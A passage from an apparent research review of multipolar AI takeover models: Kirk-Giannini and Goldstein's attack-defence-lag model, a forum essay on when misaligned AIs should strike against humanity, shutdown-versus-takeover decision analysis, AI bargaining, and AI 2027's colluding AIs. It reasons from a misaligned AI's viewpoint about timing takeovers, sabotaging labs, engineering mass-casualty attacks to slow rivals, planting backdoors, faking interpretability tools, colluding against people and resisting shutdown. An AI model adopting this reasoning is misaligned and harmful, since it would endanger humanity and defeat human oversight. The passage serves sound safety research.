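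None of them denies that some project will be the first to build a superintelligent AI. Sotala accepts that the first such AI might stop all the others, but rejects the assumption that a misaligned AI would wait for a decisive advantage before acting.

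## A model of attack time, defence time and lag

Whether the first powerful AI could stop all later ones depends on how quickly it can attack and how quickly a rival can protect itself. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein build a model from these delays. They drafted the paper during a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and no final version seems to have appeared. The center's page on Kirk-Giannini lists the paper without a journal, although it marks another paper by the pair as published.

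The model concerns how likely a single superintelligence is to shape the future, given that at least one strategic, power-seeking AI exists. This is slightly broader than asking what happens after humans lose control, because a power-seeking AI might happen to have good goals.

### The four times

The simplest version has two AIs, a leader and a follower. Four lengths of time describe them:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
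- Lag time (LT) separates the start of the leader's takeoff from the start of the follower's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a target that has not completed its defence. A completed defence always works. The leader attacks as soon as it can, the follower defends as soon as it can, and they never make a deal.

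Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes at TT + AT. The follower starts later, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. Only one AI survives if the attack comes first:

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Both AIs have the same takeoff time, so it cancels out:

AT < LT + DT

Suppose an attack takes 20 days, the lag is 15 days and a defence takes 10 days. The defence is ready 5 days too late, and only the leader survives. If a defence took 3 days, it would be ready 2 days early and both would survive. In either case, the result is the same whether takeoff lasted a week or a decade.

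This seems to contradict Bostrom's argument that a fast takeoff favours a single winner by widening the leader's advantage in ability. In this model, an attack succeeds if it arrives before the defence, however small that advantage is. Takeoff speed could still matter indirectly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that AIs already very advanced when takeoff ends would need less time for both attack and defence. With an attack time of 100 days, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 40, both AIs survive because the defence is ready after 90 days. If greater ability halved the attack and defence times but left the lag unchanged, the attack would take 50 days, the defence would be ready after 65, and the leader would win.

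The cancellation also fails if the two takeoffs differ in length. For example, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that making an AI safe might leave it slightly less capable. If that added ten days to the follower's takeoff, it would have the same effect as adding ten days to the lag.

### Two ways to get a probability

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways to turn guesses about them into a probability. One uses only their order. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, which is true in four of the six possible orders. In the other two, the attack time is the longest, and the result depends on whether the lag and defence time add up to more than the attack time.

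Their example is someone who expects a lag of months, an attack time of days and a defence time about half as long as the attack time:

| Order, longest first | Example probability | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| LT, AT, DT | 0.70 | One |
| LT, DT, AT | 0.20 | One |
| DT, AT, LT | 0.01 | One |
| DT, LT, AT | 0.01 | One |
| AT, LT, DT | 0.04 | One or two |
| AT, DT, LT | 0.04 | One or two |

The first four rows add up to 0.92, so the probability of a single survivor could be anywhere from 0.92 to 1. The probabilities in the table illustrate the method and are not a forecast.

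The other way is to give each time a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean and a standard deviation, which measures spread. The leader wins if LT + DT − AT is above zero. If the three times vary independently, this margin also has a normal distribution. Its mean is the mean of LT plus the mean of DT minus the mean of AT, and its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the three squared standard deviations.

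In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the means are 15 for LT, 30 for AT and 3 for DT, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. The margin then has a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of about 4.4, so the probability of a single survivor is about 0.003. In another example, the means are 60 for LT, 6 for AT and 3 for DT, and the probability is almost 1.

These results are so extreme partly because the standard deviations are small. Suppose instead that LT, AT and DT have means of 30, 45 and 15 days and standard deviations of 20, 20 and 10 days. The mean margin is then 30 + 15 − 45 = 0 and its standard deviation is 30 days, so there is a 50 percent chance of a single survivor. Cutting the mean attack time to 30 days raises the mean margin to 15 days, or half a standard deviation, and the probability to about 69 percent.

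Normal distributions allow negative times, which are impossible. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say this is safe to ignore unless the predictions need to be extremely precise. It matters a little more with wide distributions like these, and excluding negative times would raise the two results to about 55 and 73 percent.

The same example also shows how often the leader faces a working rival. If the attack time is shorter than the lag, the attack comes before the follower finishes its takeoff and can respond. With the original means, this happens about 30 percent of the time. In another 20 percent of cases, the leader destroys a follower that is already preparing its defence. Both AIs survive in the remaining 50 percent. A single survivor in this model is always the result of an attack, so it does not imply that there was no conflict.

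### Is attack faster than defence?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that both the defence time and the lag are likely to exceed the attack time. Either condition would be enough for the leader to win, so someone 80 percent sure that defence takes longer than attack would have to put the chance of a single survivor at 80 percent or higher, even if the lag were almost zero.

The argument for fast attacks comes from cybersecurity, since AIs might fight largely by breaking into each other's computers. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has not fixed. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, there is only a 1 percent chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found. Even if each side finds 99, the attacker has a 99 percent chance of knowing the one flaw that the defender missed. If both find all 100, the attack fails.

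More investment can therefore shift the advantage to the defender, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge, citing Garfinkel and Dafoe. This may matter a great deal for superintelligent AIs, which might be able to find nearly every flaw. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also cite Slayton as more sceptical that attackers have an advantage in cyber conflict.

A defending AI could survive with many flaws unfixed if it had copied itself onto computers unknown to the attacker. An attack might also require destroying data centres, which could take much longer than breaking into them. The cybersecurity argument is strongest if the AIs fight only over networks and neither can hide.

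They suggest that the lag between the leader and the next AI would be shorter with more projects and longer with unpredictable jumps in ability, because the second project might take a long time to make the same jump. A later section covers current evidence on lag and cyber attacks.

### When the leader might hold back

The leader might choose not to attack even if it would probably win. To allow for this, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that each AI maximises expected utility, meaning that it weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. The leader attacks if its chance of victory is greater than

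(value of peace − value of failure) / (value of victory − value of failure)

Suppose a leader values victory at 100, peace at 40 and a failed attack at 20. It will attack if its chance of winning is above 25 percent. If retaliation would reduce the value of a failed attack to −100, it will attack only if that chance is above 70 percent. A leader with a 92 percent chance of winning would attack in both cases.

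A leader that would lose nothing by failing should attack if it has any chance of succeeding. The follower will defend even if a defence has only a small chance of being ready in time, because being caught without one is disastrous. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

Retaliation and the loss of valuable trade are two such penalties. Nuclear weapons might supply a third if a state protected the rival AI. IAPS points out that states can protect their nuclear command systems from cyberattacks by keeping them disconnected from outside networks.

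Developers could also make victory less attractive. They might give an AI goals that it can satisfy with limited resources, or make it care much less about the distant future. In the example above, reducing the value of victory from 100 to 50 raises the required chance from 25 to 67 percent.

They also propose giving each AI less information about its rivals, so that it is less confident of winning. This conflicts with the usual view in political science that private information causes wars. They explain that information normally helps prevent war by making a deal possible, but their model rules out deals. If AIs can bargain, secrecy might therefore cause an attack instead of preventing one.

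### Changing roles and uncertain positions

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein next let either AI attack or defend. The follower's attack comes at LT + TT + AT and the leader's defence is ready at TT + DT, so the follower can beat a defending leader only if LT + AT < DT. They think this makes little difference, because a follower that prepares an attack risks being attacked first, and a leader whose attack fails is about as well off as one that defended successfully. But their model has only one round of moves. In a longer contest, a leader that had spent its time on a failed attack might have no defence against the follower's counterattack.

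An AI may also not know whether it is ahead of its rival. It might be certain that the gap is six months but think it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that this uncertainty makes defence more attractive, because the AI is less likely to win by attacking and more likely to be attacked.

That reasoning works only if a defence could be ready in time. Suppose that, with the six-month lag, an attack takes 20 days and a defence takes 30. If the AI is behind and its rival attacks, the AI will lose even if it has started a defence. Uncertainty about who is ahead should therefore be most likely to prevent attacks when the lag is short and attacks are slow, but in that case both AIs might have survived anyway.

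### More than two AIs

To become the only survivor, the leader must defeat every rival, and each one adds a condition of the form AT < LT + DT. The leader may also have to divide its resources between several attacks, which slows each one. If it had a 92 percent chance of defeating each rival and the results were independent, its chance of defeating them all would be 72 percent with four rivals and 43 percent with ten.

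The results would probably not be independent. If AIs are built as similarly as Hubinger expects, one flaw might expose all of them to the same attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making AIs more varied, so that the leader would need a different attack for each. They concede that this variety could make it harder to align all the AIs by one method.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also expect each AI to be more cautious when there are more of them, since any of its rivals might attack it. Together with uncertainty about who is ahead, this caution should make it more likely that several AIs survive. But several could also survive a terrible war. If a leader destroyed eight of its nine rivals, two AIs would remain, which is a multipolar outcome in the model. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave such partial victories for future work.

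### If outcomes are uncertain or deals are possible

The condition AT < LT + DT makes victory either certain or impossible. In most economic models of conflict, each side instead has a chance of winning that depends on its resources. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest a formula based on the computing power that each side devotes to the conflict:

P(leader wins) = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

Here C₁ is the leader's computing power, C₂ is the follower's, and m determines how much an advantage counts. A leader with twice the follower's computing power has a 67 percent chance of winning if m is 1 and an 80 percent chance if m is 2.

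For a given lead, a faster takeoff gives the leader a better chance of winning. In the previous section, a three-month lead made an AI 1.2 times as capable as its rival if ability doubled every year and 8 times as capable if it doubled every month. If we use ability in place of computing power and set m to 1, the leader's chance of winning is about 54 percent with yearly doubling and 89 percent with monthly doubling. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows how an advantage in ability translates into victory.

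The assumption that AIs cannot bargain may be even more important. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend it with Fearon's two explanations for war, private information and the inability to commit to a deal. They argue that the follower has no reason to make concessions, because the leader would still gain by attacking afterwards, and the conceded resources might make that attack easier. They accept that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep a deal, making it more likely that both AIs survive.

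Credible commitments could remove the problem. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, a country that is growing stronger could prevent a pre-emptive attack by committing to limit its growth or to pay compensation. A leading AI might do the same if the follower could check that the commitment was binding.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) assumes that AIs can make fully credible commitments. Each AI adopts a bargaining procedure that can take the other's procedure into account. For example, it might demand everything if it can prove that the other will give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. Incompatible commitments can still lead to conflict, but the model gives no probability of this.

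### Where people fit in

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not include people as players in their model. They doubt that it suits a conflict between AIs and humanity, because people have no takeoff time or lag. They also expect such a conflict to be more like a conventional war than a cyber attack in which one success decides the outcome.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) uses a bargaining model of war between people and AIs. If each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and war would destroy 20 percent of the resources, each can expect to get 40 percent of the original resources, on average, by fighting. Any split that gives both sides more than 40 percent is better for both. But if each side believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 56 percent, and no split can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people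 and AIs because AIs' abilities are hard to measure. He also expects AIs to keep growing stronger, which would make it hard for people to trust a deal with them.

His analysis covers AIs roughly as powerful as humanity, so it applies mainly to the period before people lose control. A conflict in that period could still affect which AIs survive. A leader fighting people might take longer to prepare an attack on its rival.

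Developers could also shorten the defence time by fixing flaws in their AIs before releasing them. In the earlier illustration, reducing the mean defence time from 15 days to 5 lowers the probability of a single survivor from 50 to about 37 percent.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suggest limiting the resources available to AIs. With an attack time of 100, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51, the leader narrowly wins, because defence time and lag add up to 101. If scarcity makes both attack and defence take 50 percent longer, the attack takes 150 while defence time and lag add up to 126, so both AIs survive. But slowing both by the same percentage can save the follower only if attack is slower than defence to begin with, and they think attack is probably faster.

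### Would several AIs be safer for people?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that several AIs would be safer for humanity than one. Suppose each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned with human values. If a single AI takes over, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If many AIs share power, about 10 percent of them will be on humanity's side. People might also keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small countries do, even if most AIs were misaligned.

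The example assumes that alignment varies from one AI to the next. If all the AIs came from similar training, there might be a 10 percent chance that all were aligned and a 90 percent chance that none was. Humanity would then be no more likely to have an ally with many AIs than with one. The argument is also weaker after a loss of control to misaligned AIs, because there may be no aligned AI left. In that case, people would have to rely on coalitions, or on AIs that shared only some of their values.

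Humanity could also die as a bystander in a war between AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge this and accept that, if lasting conflict were likely enough, it might be safer to gamble on one AI being aligned. Suppose humanity had a 50 percent chance of surviving among several AIs at peace and no chance if they went to war. Several AIs would then offer better odds than the 10 percent gamble as long as the chance of war was below 80 percent.

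Goldstein's later paper gives some reasons to think bystanders would be hard to protect. Human armies sometimes spare the other side's civilians so that their own will be spared, but AIs may have no civilians to protect in return. Their data centres may also be inside human cities. He makes these points about wars between AIs and people, but an AI attacking a rival's data centre in a city would also endanger the people there.

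Suffering matters as well as survival, and Tomasik's concern about it counts in favour of a single AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that readers who think one AI would be safer can reverse the paper's recommendations. Some of those recommendations have other drawbacks. Encouraging more AI projects, for example, would shorten the lag but make it harder for people to agree not to build dangerous AIs, or to find and disable them before they took control.

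## A model of many misaligned AIs that must strike early or wait

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's timing model leaves out humans and gives each AI a single move. A forum essay on misaligned AIs instead assumes that new AIs keep arriving and that none is yet strong enough to be sure of beating humanity. Each AI must decide when to try. Waiting makes it stronger but also gives rivals time to appear.

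The essay responds to a common story, usually about a single misaligned AI, in which the AI hides its goals for years while it gathers power. It assumes instead that there are many misaligned AIs, each of which wants to fill the universe with its own favourite thing. An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants pencils are then enemies. So are two versions of the same program, if an update changed the goal from blue paperclips to red ones. An AI that expects such an update has a reason to act before its replacement arrives.

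### Chance of victory divided by the number of rivals

Call P(t) the chance that an AI striking at time t beats humanity, and N(t) the number of AIs, including itself, that would then fight over what is left. If they all have equal odds in that fight, then

chance of ending up in control = P(t) / N(t)

The author treats N as an effective number, not necessarily a simple count of AIs. It grows more slowly if early AIs can use their head start to hold back newcomers, and faster if newcomers benefit from better research and fewer bugs.

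In the first scenario, P starts at 1 percent and doubles every year until it reaches 100 percent, while N starts at 1 and grows by 50 percent each year. The second scenario swaps the two growth rates.

| Year of strike | AI's power grows faster (P ÷ N) | Rivals grow faster (P ÷ N) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% ÷ 1 = 1% | 1% ÷ 1 = 1% |
| 3 | 8% ÷ 3.4 = 2.4% | 3.4% ÷ 8 = 0.4% |
| 6.6 | 100% ÷ 14.8 = 6.8% | 14.8% ÷ 100 = 0.15% |
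| 10 | 100% ÷ 57.7 = 1.7% | 57.7% ÷ 1,024 = 0.06% |

In the first scenario, the AI should wait about 6.6 years and strike as soon as it is sure of beating humanity, because waiting longer would help only its rivals. In the second, it should strike immediately, with a 1 in 100 chance of success. This holds for any starting chance, even one in a million, because each year of waiting would cut that chance by a quarter.

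AIs that are bad at improving themselves are therefore the most likely to attack early, and the author expects a series of doomed attempts from them. Even so, one could eventually succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of beating humanity, the chance that at least one had succeeded would pass 50 percent at the 69th attempt. But people would probably tighten security after the first few.

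In the model, an AI also does better with a quick plan than a sure one. Suppose the AI in the first scenario had another plan, whose chance of success reached its maximum of 50 percent after four years. About five AIs would exist by then, so the AI's chance of final control would be 9.9 percent, compared with 6.8 percent if it waited for certainty.

### How quickly do serious rivals arrive?

These growth rates are not forecasts. The author thinks rivals will probably outpace any one AI, because taking over the world is hard and early AIs will be flawed. The author finds this reassuring, since failed attacks would warn people. One commenter objected that if an AI strikes in desperation because stronger ones are about to appear, the stronger ones would be either misaligned, so the warning would come too late, or aligned, so people would not need it. This objection seems hasty, because in the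 second scenario an AI needs more than eleven years to become sure of beating humanity, which would leave people plenty of time to act on early failures.

Data on AI models give some idea of N, though the answer depends on which models count as serious rivals. About 30 public models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations by April 2025, and the median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) is 165 by the end of 2028. That growth is roughly 60 percent a year, close to the slower of the essay's two rates. But the paper forecasts that the number of models released each year using at least a tenth as much computation as the largest training run will stay at about 14 to 16.

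If only models that close to the front could compete, N would hardly grow. With N fixed at 15 and P doubling from 1 percent, waiting would raise an AI's chance of final control from 0.07 to 6.7 percent, and even an AI that improved slowly would do better to wait. Neither count measures N directly, because most of these models may never escape control and several may share the same goals.

### Slowing rivals, joining them or stopping the leader

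An AI can also try to slow the growth of its rivals. It might sabotage AI companies, or arrange for a competing AI to carry out an attack that kills hundreds or thousands of people, so that frightened governments restrict new systems. In one example with faster-growing rivals, the AI does something like this in year 3, which halves its own chance of beating humanity but cuts the growth in rivals from 100 to 20 percent a year. Its chance of final control drops to 0.2 percent, then climbs to about 2 percent some ten years later, twice what it would have had by striking at the start. If the slowdown takes until year 6, there are already so many rivals that its chance never gets above about 0.6 percent, even if the effort doesn't reduce its chance of beating humanity. In that case it would have done better to strike at the start.

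AIs might also pool their knowledge, so that their joint power grows faster than the number of new competitors. They could destroy any AI that refused to join, wait until they were certain to beat humanity, and fight each other afterwards. The author considers this the worst case for people but doubts that such a coalition would last. A slow-growing member would want to destroy a fast-growing one before falling too far behind. An AI whose goal required living humans would have to betray allies that planned to kill everyone. An AI trying to look friendly could earn trust by informing on the others.

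*A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying*, another forum essay, considers whether people could protect themselves by playing misaligned AIs off against each other. It compares humanity to a pre-industrial tribe visited by two industrial nations. One reply was that colonial powers fought each other constantly, and that local peoples picked sides. This history suggests that a common opponent is not enough to keep powerful rivals at peace, but picking sides did not always protect the locals. The Tlaxcalans helped Cortés defeat the Aztecs, and they also came under Spanish rule.

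Beating humanity might also give the winner enough power to defeat the other AIs. In that case, whenever one AI came close to victory, all the others would have a reason to help people stop it. People could survive for a while this way, although the AIs would protect them only from attacks that threatened the AIs too.

### Why two AIs might not wait together

The author illustrates the difficulty of cooperation with a payoff table for two AIs. Higher numbers are better for the AI that gets them.

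| What happens | First AI gets | Second AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 50 | 50 |
| Only the first attacks | 51 | 10 |
| Only the second attacks | 10 | 51 |
| Both attack | 20 | 20 |

If both wait, they are sure to defeat humanity and then have even odds against each other. But each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking gets it 51 instead of 50 if the other waits, and 20 instead of 10 if the other attacks. So both attack and get 20, although both could have had 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the numbers are percentage chances of final control, there is a 60 percent chance that neither AI wins when both attack, which might be good for people.

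The dilemma depends on a very small difference in payoffs. If attacking an AI that waits were worth 49 instead of 51, two AIs that trusted each other would both wait. That trust would have to be strong, because an AI would still do better to attack if it thought there was more than a 9 percent chance that the other would attack.

People often escape such dilemmas because a court or a government punishes whoever breaks a deal. The author argues that only another AI could punish these two AIs, and that it would want to destroy both.

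### If the AIs can divide the prize

Several commenters questioned the assumption that only one goal can win. An AI that wants red paperclips and one that wants blue could agree to fill 70 percent of the universe with red and 30 percent with blue, if that matched their relative strength. Political scientists count indivisible prizes, such as a holy city, among the causes of war. But matter and energy seem easier to divide, and Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* follows Fearon in treating indivisible prizes as rare in practice.

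An AI may strike at the same time whether it expects the victorious AIs to divide the resources or fight over them. Suppose 15 AIs defeat humanity. Fighting gives each a one-in-15 chance of taking everything, while an equal division guarantees each a fifteenth. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount is indifferent between the two, so P/N still describes its prospects. It would prefer to divide if fighting destroyed some of the resources.

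The timing changes if extra resources matter less to an AI the more it has. Suppose it values them by their square root, so that a quarter of the universe is worth half as much as the whole. A guaranteed share of 1/N is then worth 1/√N, and the AI should compare P/√N at different dates. When P grows by half each year and N doubles, P/N falls by 25 percent a year but P/√N rises by 6 percent. After about 11.4 years the AI would be sure of beating humanity and would share the universe with some 2,600 others. Its share would be worth about 2 percent of the whole to it, compared with 1 percent from striking at the start, so it should now wait instead of striking at once.

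This requires a division that the AIs can enforce. One commenter noted that AIs might be able to prove what they believe and intend, which people cannot do. Another replied that two human superpowers can't guarantee peace by signing a contract, and that each AI would keep scheming to get the other's share.

The researcher Joe Carlsmith discusses such deals in *Scheming AIs* (2023). One AI might inspect another's code and find a binding promise to share the gains of a takeover. With neural networks like today's, the AI making the promise would have to rewrite itself so that the promise was binding, and the other would have to understand its workings well enough to check. They would probably also have to hide that understanding from people. Carlsmith thinks these are strong assumptions for AIs only somewhat more capable than humans, though less so for superintelligences.

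Deals between generations of AIs are harder still. An AI might leave a hidden flaw in some code so that a later model could escape, hoping for a share of power in return. But the later model may not exist yet, and once free it could refuse to share it. Yudkowsky has suggested that capable AIs could cooperate anyway by predicting each other's choices accurately enough. Carlsmith worries more that AIs trained in similar ways will have similar values, and so will help each other without any deal.

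### What an AI gives up by striking

The model also assumes that an AI gets nothing unless it ends up in control, which is why odds of one in a million can be worth taking. The AIs in the timing model also weighed the value of peace and the cost of failure. Carlsmith (2025), in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, considers both, along with how much an AI dislikes what it would have to do to gain power. An AI content with its ordinary work might pass up a 1 percent chance of gaining power. Carlsmith adds that failure matters little to an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, because it expects to succeed. Failure should matter most to the weak AIs that, according to the forum essay, would attack first.

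People could improve the alternative to an early strike by offering a deal. Redwood Research proposes paying early misaligned AIs to reveal their misalignment and help make later systems safe, for instance by donating to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. The proposal is meant for AIs with at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. In the essay's second scenario, an AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would accept any guaranteed share above 1 percent. If it thought people had only an even chance of keeping their word, it would want more than 2 percent. If the value it placed on resources grew with the square root of their amount, those figures would fall to 0.01 and 0.04 percent. Redwood Research considers the credibility of human promises the main obstacle.

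Waiting is also less attractive to an AI if people might switch it off in the meantime. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a single AI in this position. In one example, people have a 1 percent chance of shutting the AI down at each step, and the AI values each step 1 percent less than the one before. Staying under human control is then worth about 50 steps of reward, and taking over is worth 99 steps minus whatever the AI loses in the takeover. The AI gains by taking over if that loss is below roughly 49 steps.

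Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so waiting brings no advantage and the AI confronts people either immediately or never. If the AI's odds instead grow over time, as in the forum essay, waiting may be worthwhile despite the risk of shutdown. In the first scenario, waiting a year multiplies the AI's chance of final control by 1.33. If people had more than a 25 percent chance each year of shutting it down or replacing it, the AI would do better to strike at once. Saklakov leaves the case of several AIs for future work but suggests that one misaligned AI might confront people early to get ahead of another.

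The assumption of equal odds in the final contest is also a simplification. If one of 15 AIs were twice as strong as each of the others and odds were proportional to strength, its chance would be 2 in 16, or 12.5 percent, instead of 6.7 percent. The strongest AI therefore has more reason to wait than the average one, although Carlsmith notes that rivals whose power was also growing quickly would put pressure on even a leading AI.

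### Many at the start, fewer at the end

Under the essay's assumptions, a single AI always ends up in control, however many there were when humanity lost. In the first scenario, about 15 AIs are present at that point and 14 are later destroyed. If rivals arrive quickly, there might be fewer AIs at the moment of takeover, because each one attacks as soon as it appears. If people shut down every AI that tries and fails, the one that succeeds may have little competition.

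A single AI at the end could be the result of a merger as well as a war. Fifteen AIs could merge into one agent with compromise goals, or they could divide the universe and all survive. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance that they fight until one is left, 20 percent that they merge and 30 percent that they divide the universe. Several AIs then survive in only 30 percent of cases, but the AIs have someone to bargain with in every case, and the bargaining ends in war half the time. Conflict-reduction work should therefore use the number of AIs at the start, because counting only the survivors would leave out every war that one side won.

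## The AI 2027 scenario, in which two misaligned AIs make a deal

The timing model rules out deals between AIs, and according to the forum essay, most are likely to break down. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine two misaligned AIs that reach a deal, keep it and merge into one. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking at each point what would happen next, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis.

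The scenario has two endings. In the "race" ending, which the team wrote first and found most plausible, an American company ignores signs that its AI is misaligned. People lose control, and almost everyone dies in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts that AI down and builds an aligned one. In both endings, the leading American AI makes a deal with the leading Chinese AI.

### The American lead

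OpenBrain, a fictional American company, leads the race. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. Early in 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, and by August DeepCent is only two months behind. By November the gap has grown to three months.

These short lags cover a lot of research because AIs are doing most of it by then. OpenBrain's AIs make algorithmic research 10 times as fast as usual in June 2027 and 25 times as fast in August, so two months of it equals 20 to 50 months at the ordinary pace. OpenBrain also has twice DeepCent's computing power. By mid-2028 its newest AI, Agent-5, is far beyond the best human experts in every field, whereas DeepCent-2 was only mildly superhuman at the start of that year.

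### Why Agent-5 does not attack

Bostrom's argument implies that Agent-5 should use such a lead to eliminate DeepCent-2. Kokotajlo and colleagues give only a brief reason why it doesn't: the two AIs did not want to have to fight each other. Other parts of the scenario help explain why a fight would be risky.

At the end of 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, and they still have nuclear weapons. According to a note in the scenario, Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed. If it starts settling space a few years late, it loses a tiny fraction of what it could have reached, but if a coup fails, it could lose everything. By Ord's figures, each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of 20 billion beyond reach.

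Agent-5 could not win by hacking alone. The United States tries to sabotage DeepCent after the theft but does little immediate damage, because China has moved much of its computing to a site cut off from outside networks. Agent-5 would need physical weapons, and the two countries' new factories reach a million robots a month only at the end of 2028. In the timing model's terms, the attack time is long and the lag is short. If Agent-5 needs a year to build an army and the lag is three months, both AIs survive as long as DeepCent-2 can prepare a defence within nine months.

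The AIs also benefit from looking like enemies. During 2028 they agree to support each other's interests against people. Each then persuades its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, so both governments give their AIs more factories and more control over the military.

### The terms of the deal

In 2029 the United States and China agree to end the arms race. Their AIs, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, propose that a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replace them both. Consensus-1 serves the two AIs, though people believe it will serve the two countries. Agent-5 was built to make the world safe for its predecessor, Agent-4, whose goals are to keep doing research and to gain knowledge and influence. DeepCent-2's goals are somewhat different. The scenario's "race" ending does not specify how the AIs weigh their goals against each other.

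In the slowdown ending, the American AI, Safer-4, is aligned but DeepCent-2 is not. DeepCent-2 secretly admits this to Safer-4 and asks what it would get for betraying China. Because the American side is stronger, Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 cares little about Earth, and would let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more of those resources.

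Because the two AIs do not trust each other, they design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries gradually replace their old chips under international inspection. Consensus-1 puts the treaty above any later order or attempt to retrain it.

Suppose one side breaks the deal when 30 percent of the chips on each side are new. It would then have to fight its own new chips as well as everything the other side has. If each side began with 100 units of computing power, it would have 70 against 130. Hidden data centres would not help for long, because the treaty would oblige Consensus-1 to hunt them down.

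The arithmetic is less reassuring if the two sides are unequal. Suppose computing power determines strength and the leader starts with r times as much as the follower. The leader can still outmatch everyone else until Consensus-1 runs on this fraction of its chips:

(r − 1) / 2r

A leader with twice the follower's computing power could change its mind and win until it had replaced a quarter of its chips. A leader with five times as much, the American advantage in the slowdown ending, could do so until it had replaced 40 percent. In AI 2027, both countries finish replacing their chips at about the same time, but a careful follower would ask the leader to go first.

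### From two AIs to one

After the deal in the race ending, Consensus-1 has no rival. It waits until mid-2030, when it no longer needs people, and then kills them with biological weapons. Two AIs are in power when people lose control around the end of 2027, but the period with two AIs lasts less than two years.

A takeover by several AIs might therefore be multipolar only until they merge. They might do all their important bargaining in a single negotiation, with no chance to revise the terms later. Those terms could last as long as Consensus-1 does, and would also shape how it treated any alien civilisation it met.

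### Which parts rest on forecasts

The team published separate forecasts of computing power, security, AI goals, the date of the first superhuman coder and the speed of progress after that. They did not publish a separate forecast of the deal and give no probability that it would happen.

Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's five authors, explained their method in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about the scenario. They tried to write down what they thought most likely on the most important questions, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement. They then filled in details they knew were individually improbable. Lifland recalled giving the specific goals of the misaligned AI a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

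The deal also comes late in the story, and *AI 2027* warns that its predictions are much less grounded after 2026. From October 2027, it guesses at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. Its account of the treaty is best read as one way two AIs *could* merge.

### Could the weaker AI check the deal?

The scenario gives reason to doubt that verification would work. In the slowdown ending, American and Chinese diplomats consider a treaty in December 2027. Their engineers think they could monitor it, but neither government is convinced the technology can guarantee the other's honesty, and they do nothing. The AIs solve the problem seven months later.

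In the race ending, Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless, and OpenBrain believes it. DeepCent-2 later has to inspect Consensus-1, which Agent-5 helped design. Agent-5 is more capable than DeepCent-2 and might hide something in Consensus-1 too. If DeepCent-2 suspected this, it might refuse to sign the deal.

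Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that anyone able to align a superintelligence to a written set of principles could also align it to a treaty. That would solve the problem of building Consensus-1, but the weaker party would still need to confirm that the stronger one had built what it promised. DeepCent-2 might insist on a simpler design that it fully understood, even if that made Consensus-1 less capable.

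### Does a deal need equal power?

Two AIs with very unequal power can still make a deal, though its terms would be more lopsided. Suppose Agent-5 has a 99 percent chance of winning a war against DeepCent-2, and the war would destroy 2 percent of all resources. Fighting would then leave Agent-5 with about 97 percent of the original resources on average, and DeepCent-2 with about 1 percent. If both value resources in proportion to their amount, any deal that gives DeepCent-2 between 1 and 3 percent and Agent-5 the rest is better for both than war.

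The difficulty is that Agent-5 is improving faster, so DeepCent-2 would have to get binding terms while China's weapons could still do serious damage.

To make a deal, the AIs must also be able to divide what they are competing for. This seems the easiest condition to meet here, since both mainly want resources for their projects and there is plenty of space to share.

Finally, people have to let the AIs replace the world's chips. In the scenario they agree gladly, because they think they are getting peace and because AIs already advise both governments. Lifland doubts that a misaligned AI would do better by escaping from its developer, since it would struggle to get enough chips to keep up with the AIs still inside the companies. By staying, it could gain control of the company and then of the government. The deal would be much harder to make if officials discovered what the AIs were planning.

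### A scenario with more rivals

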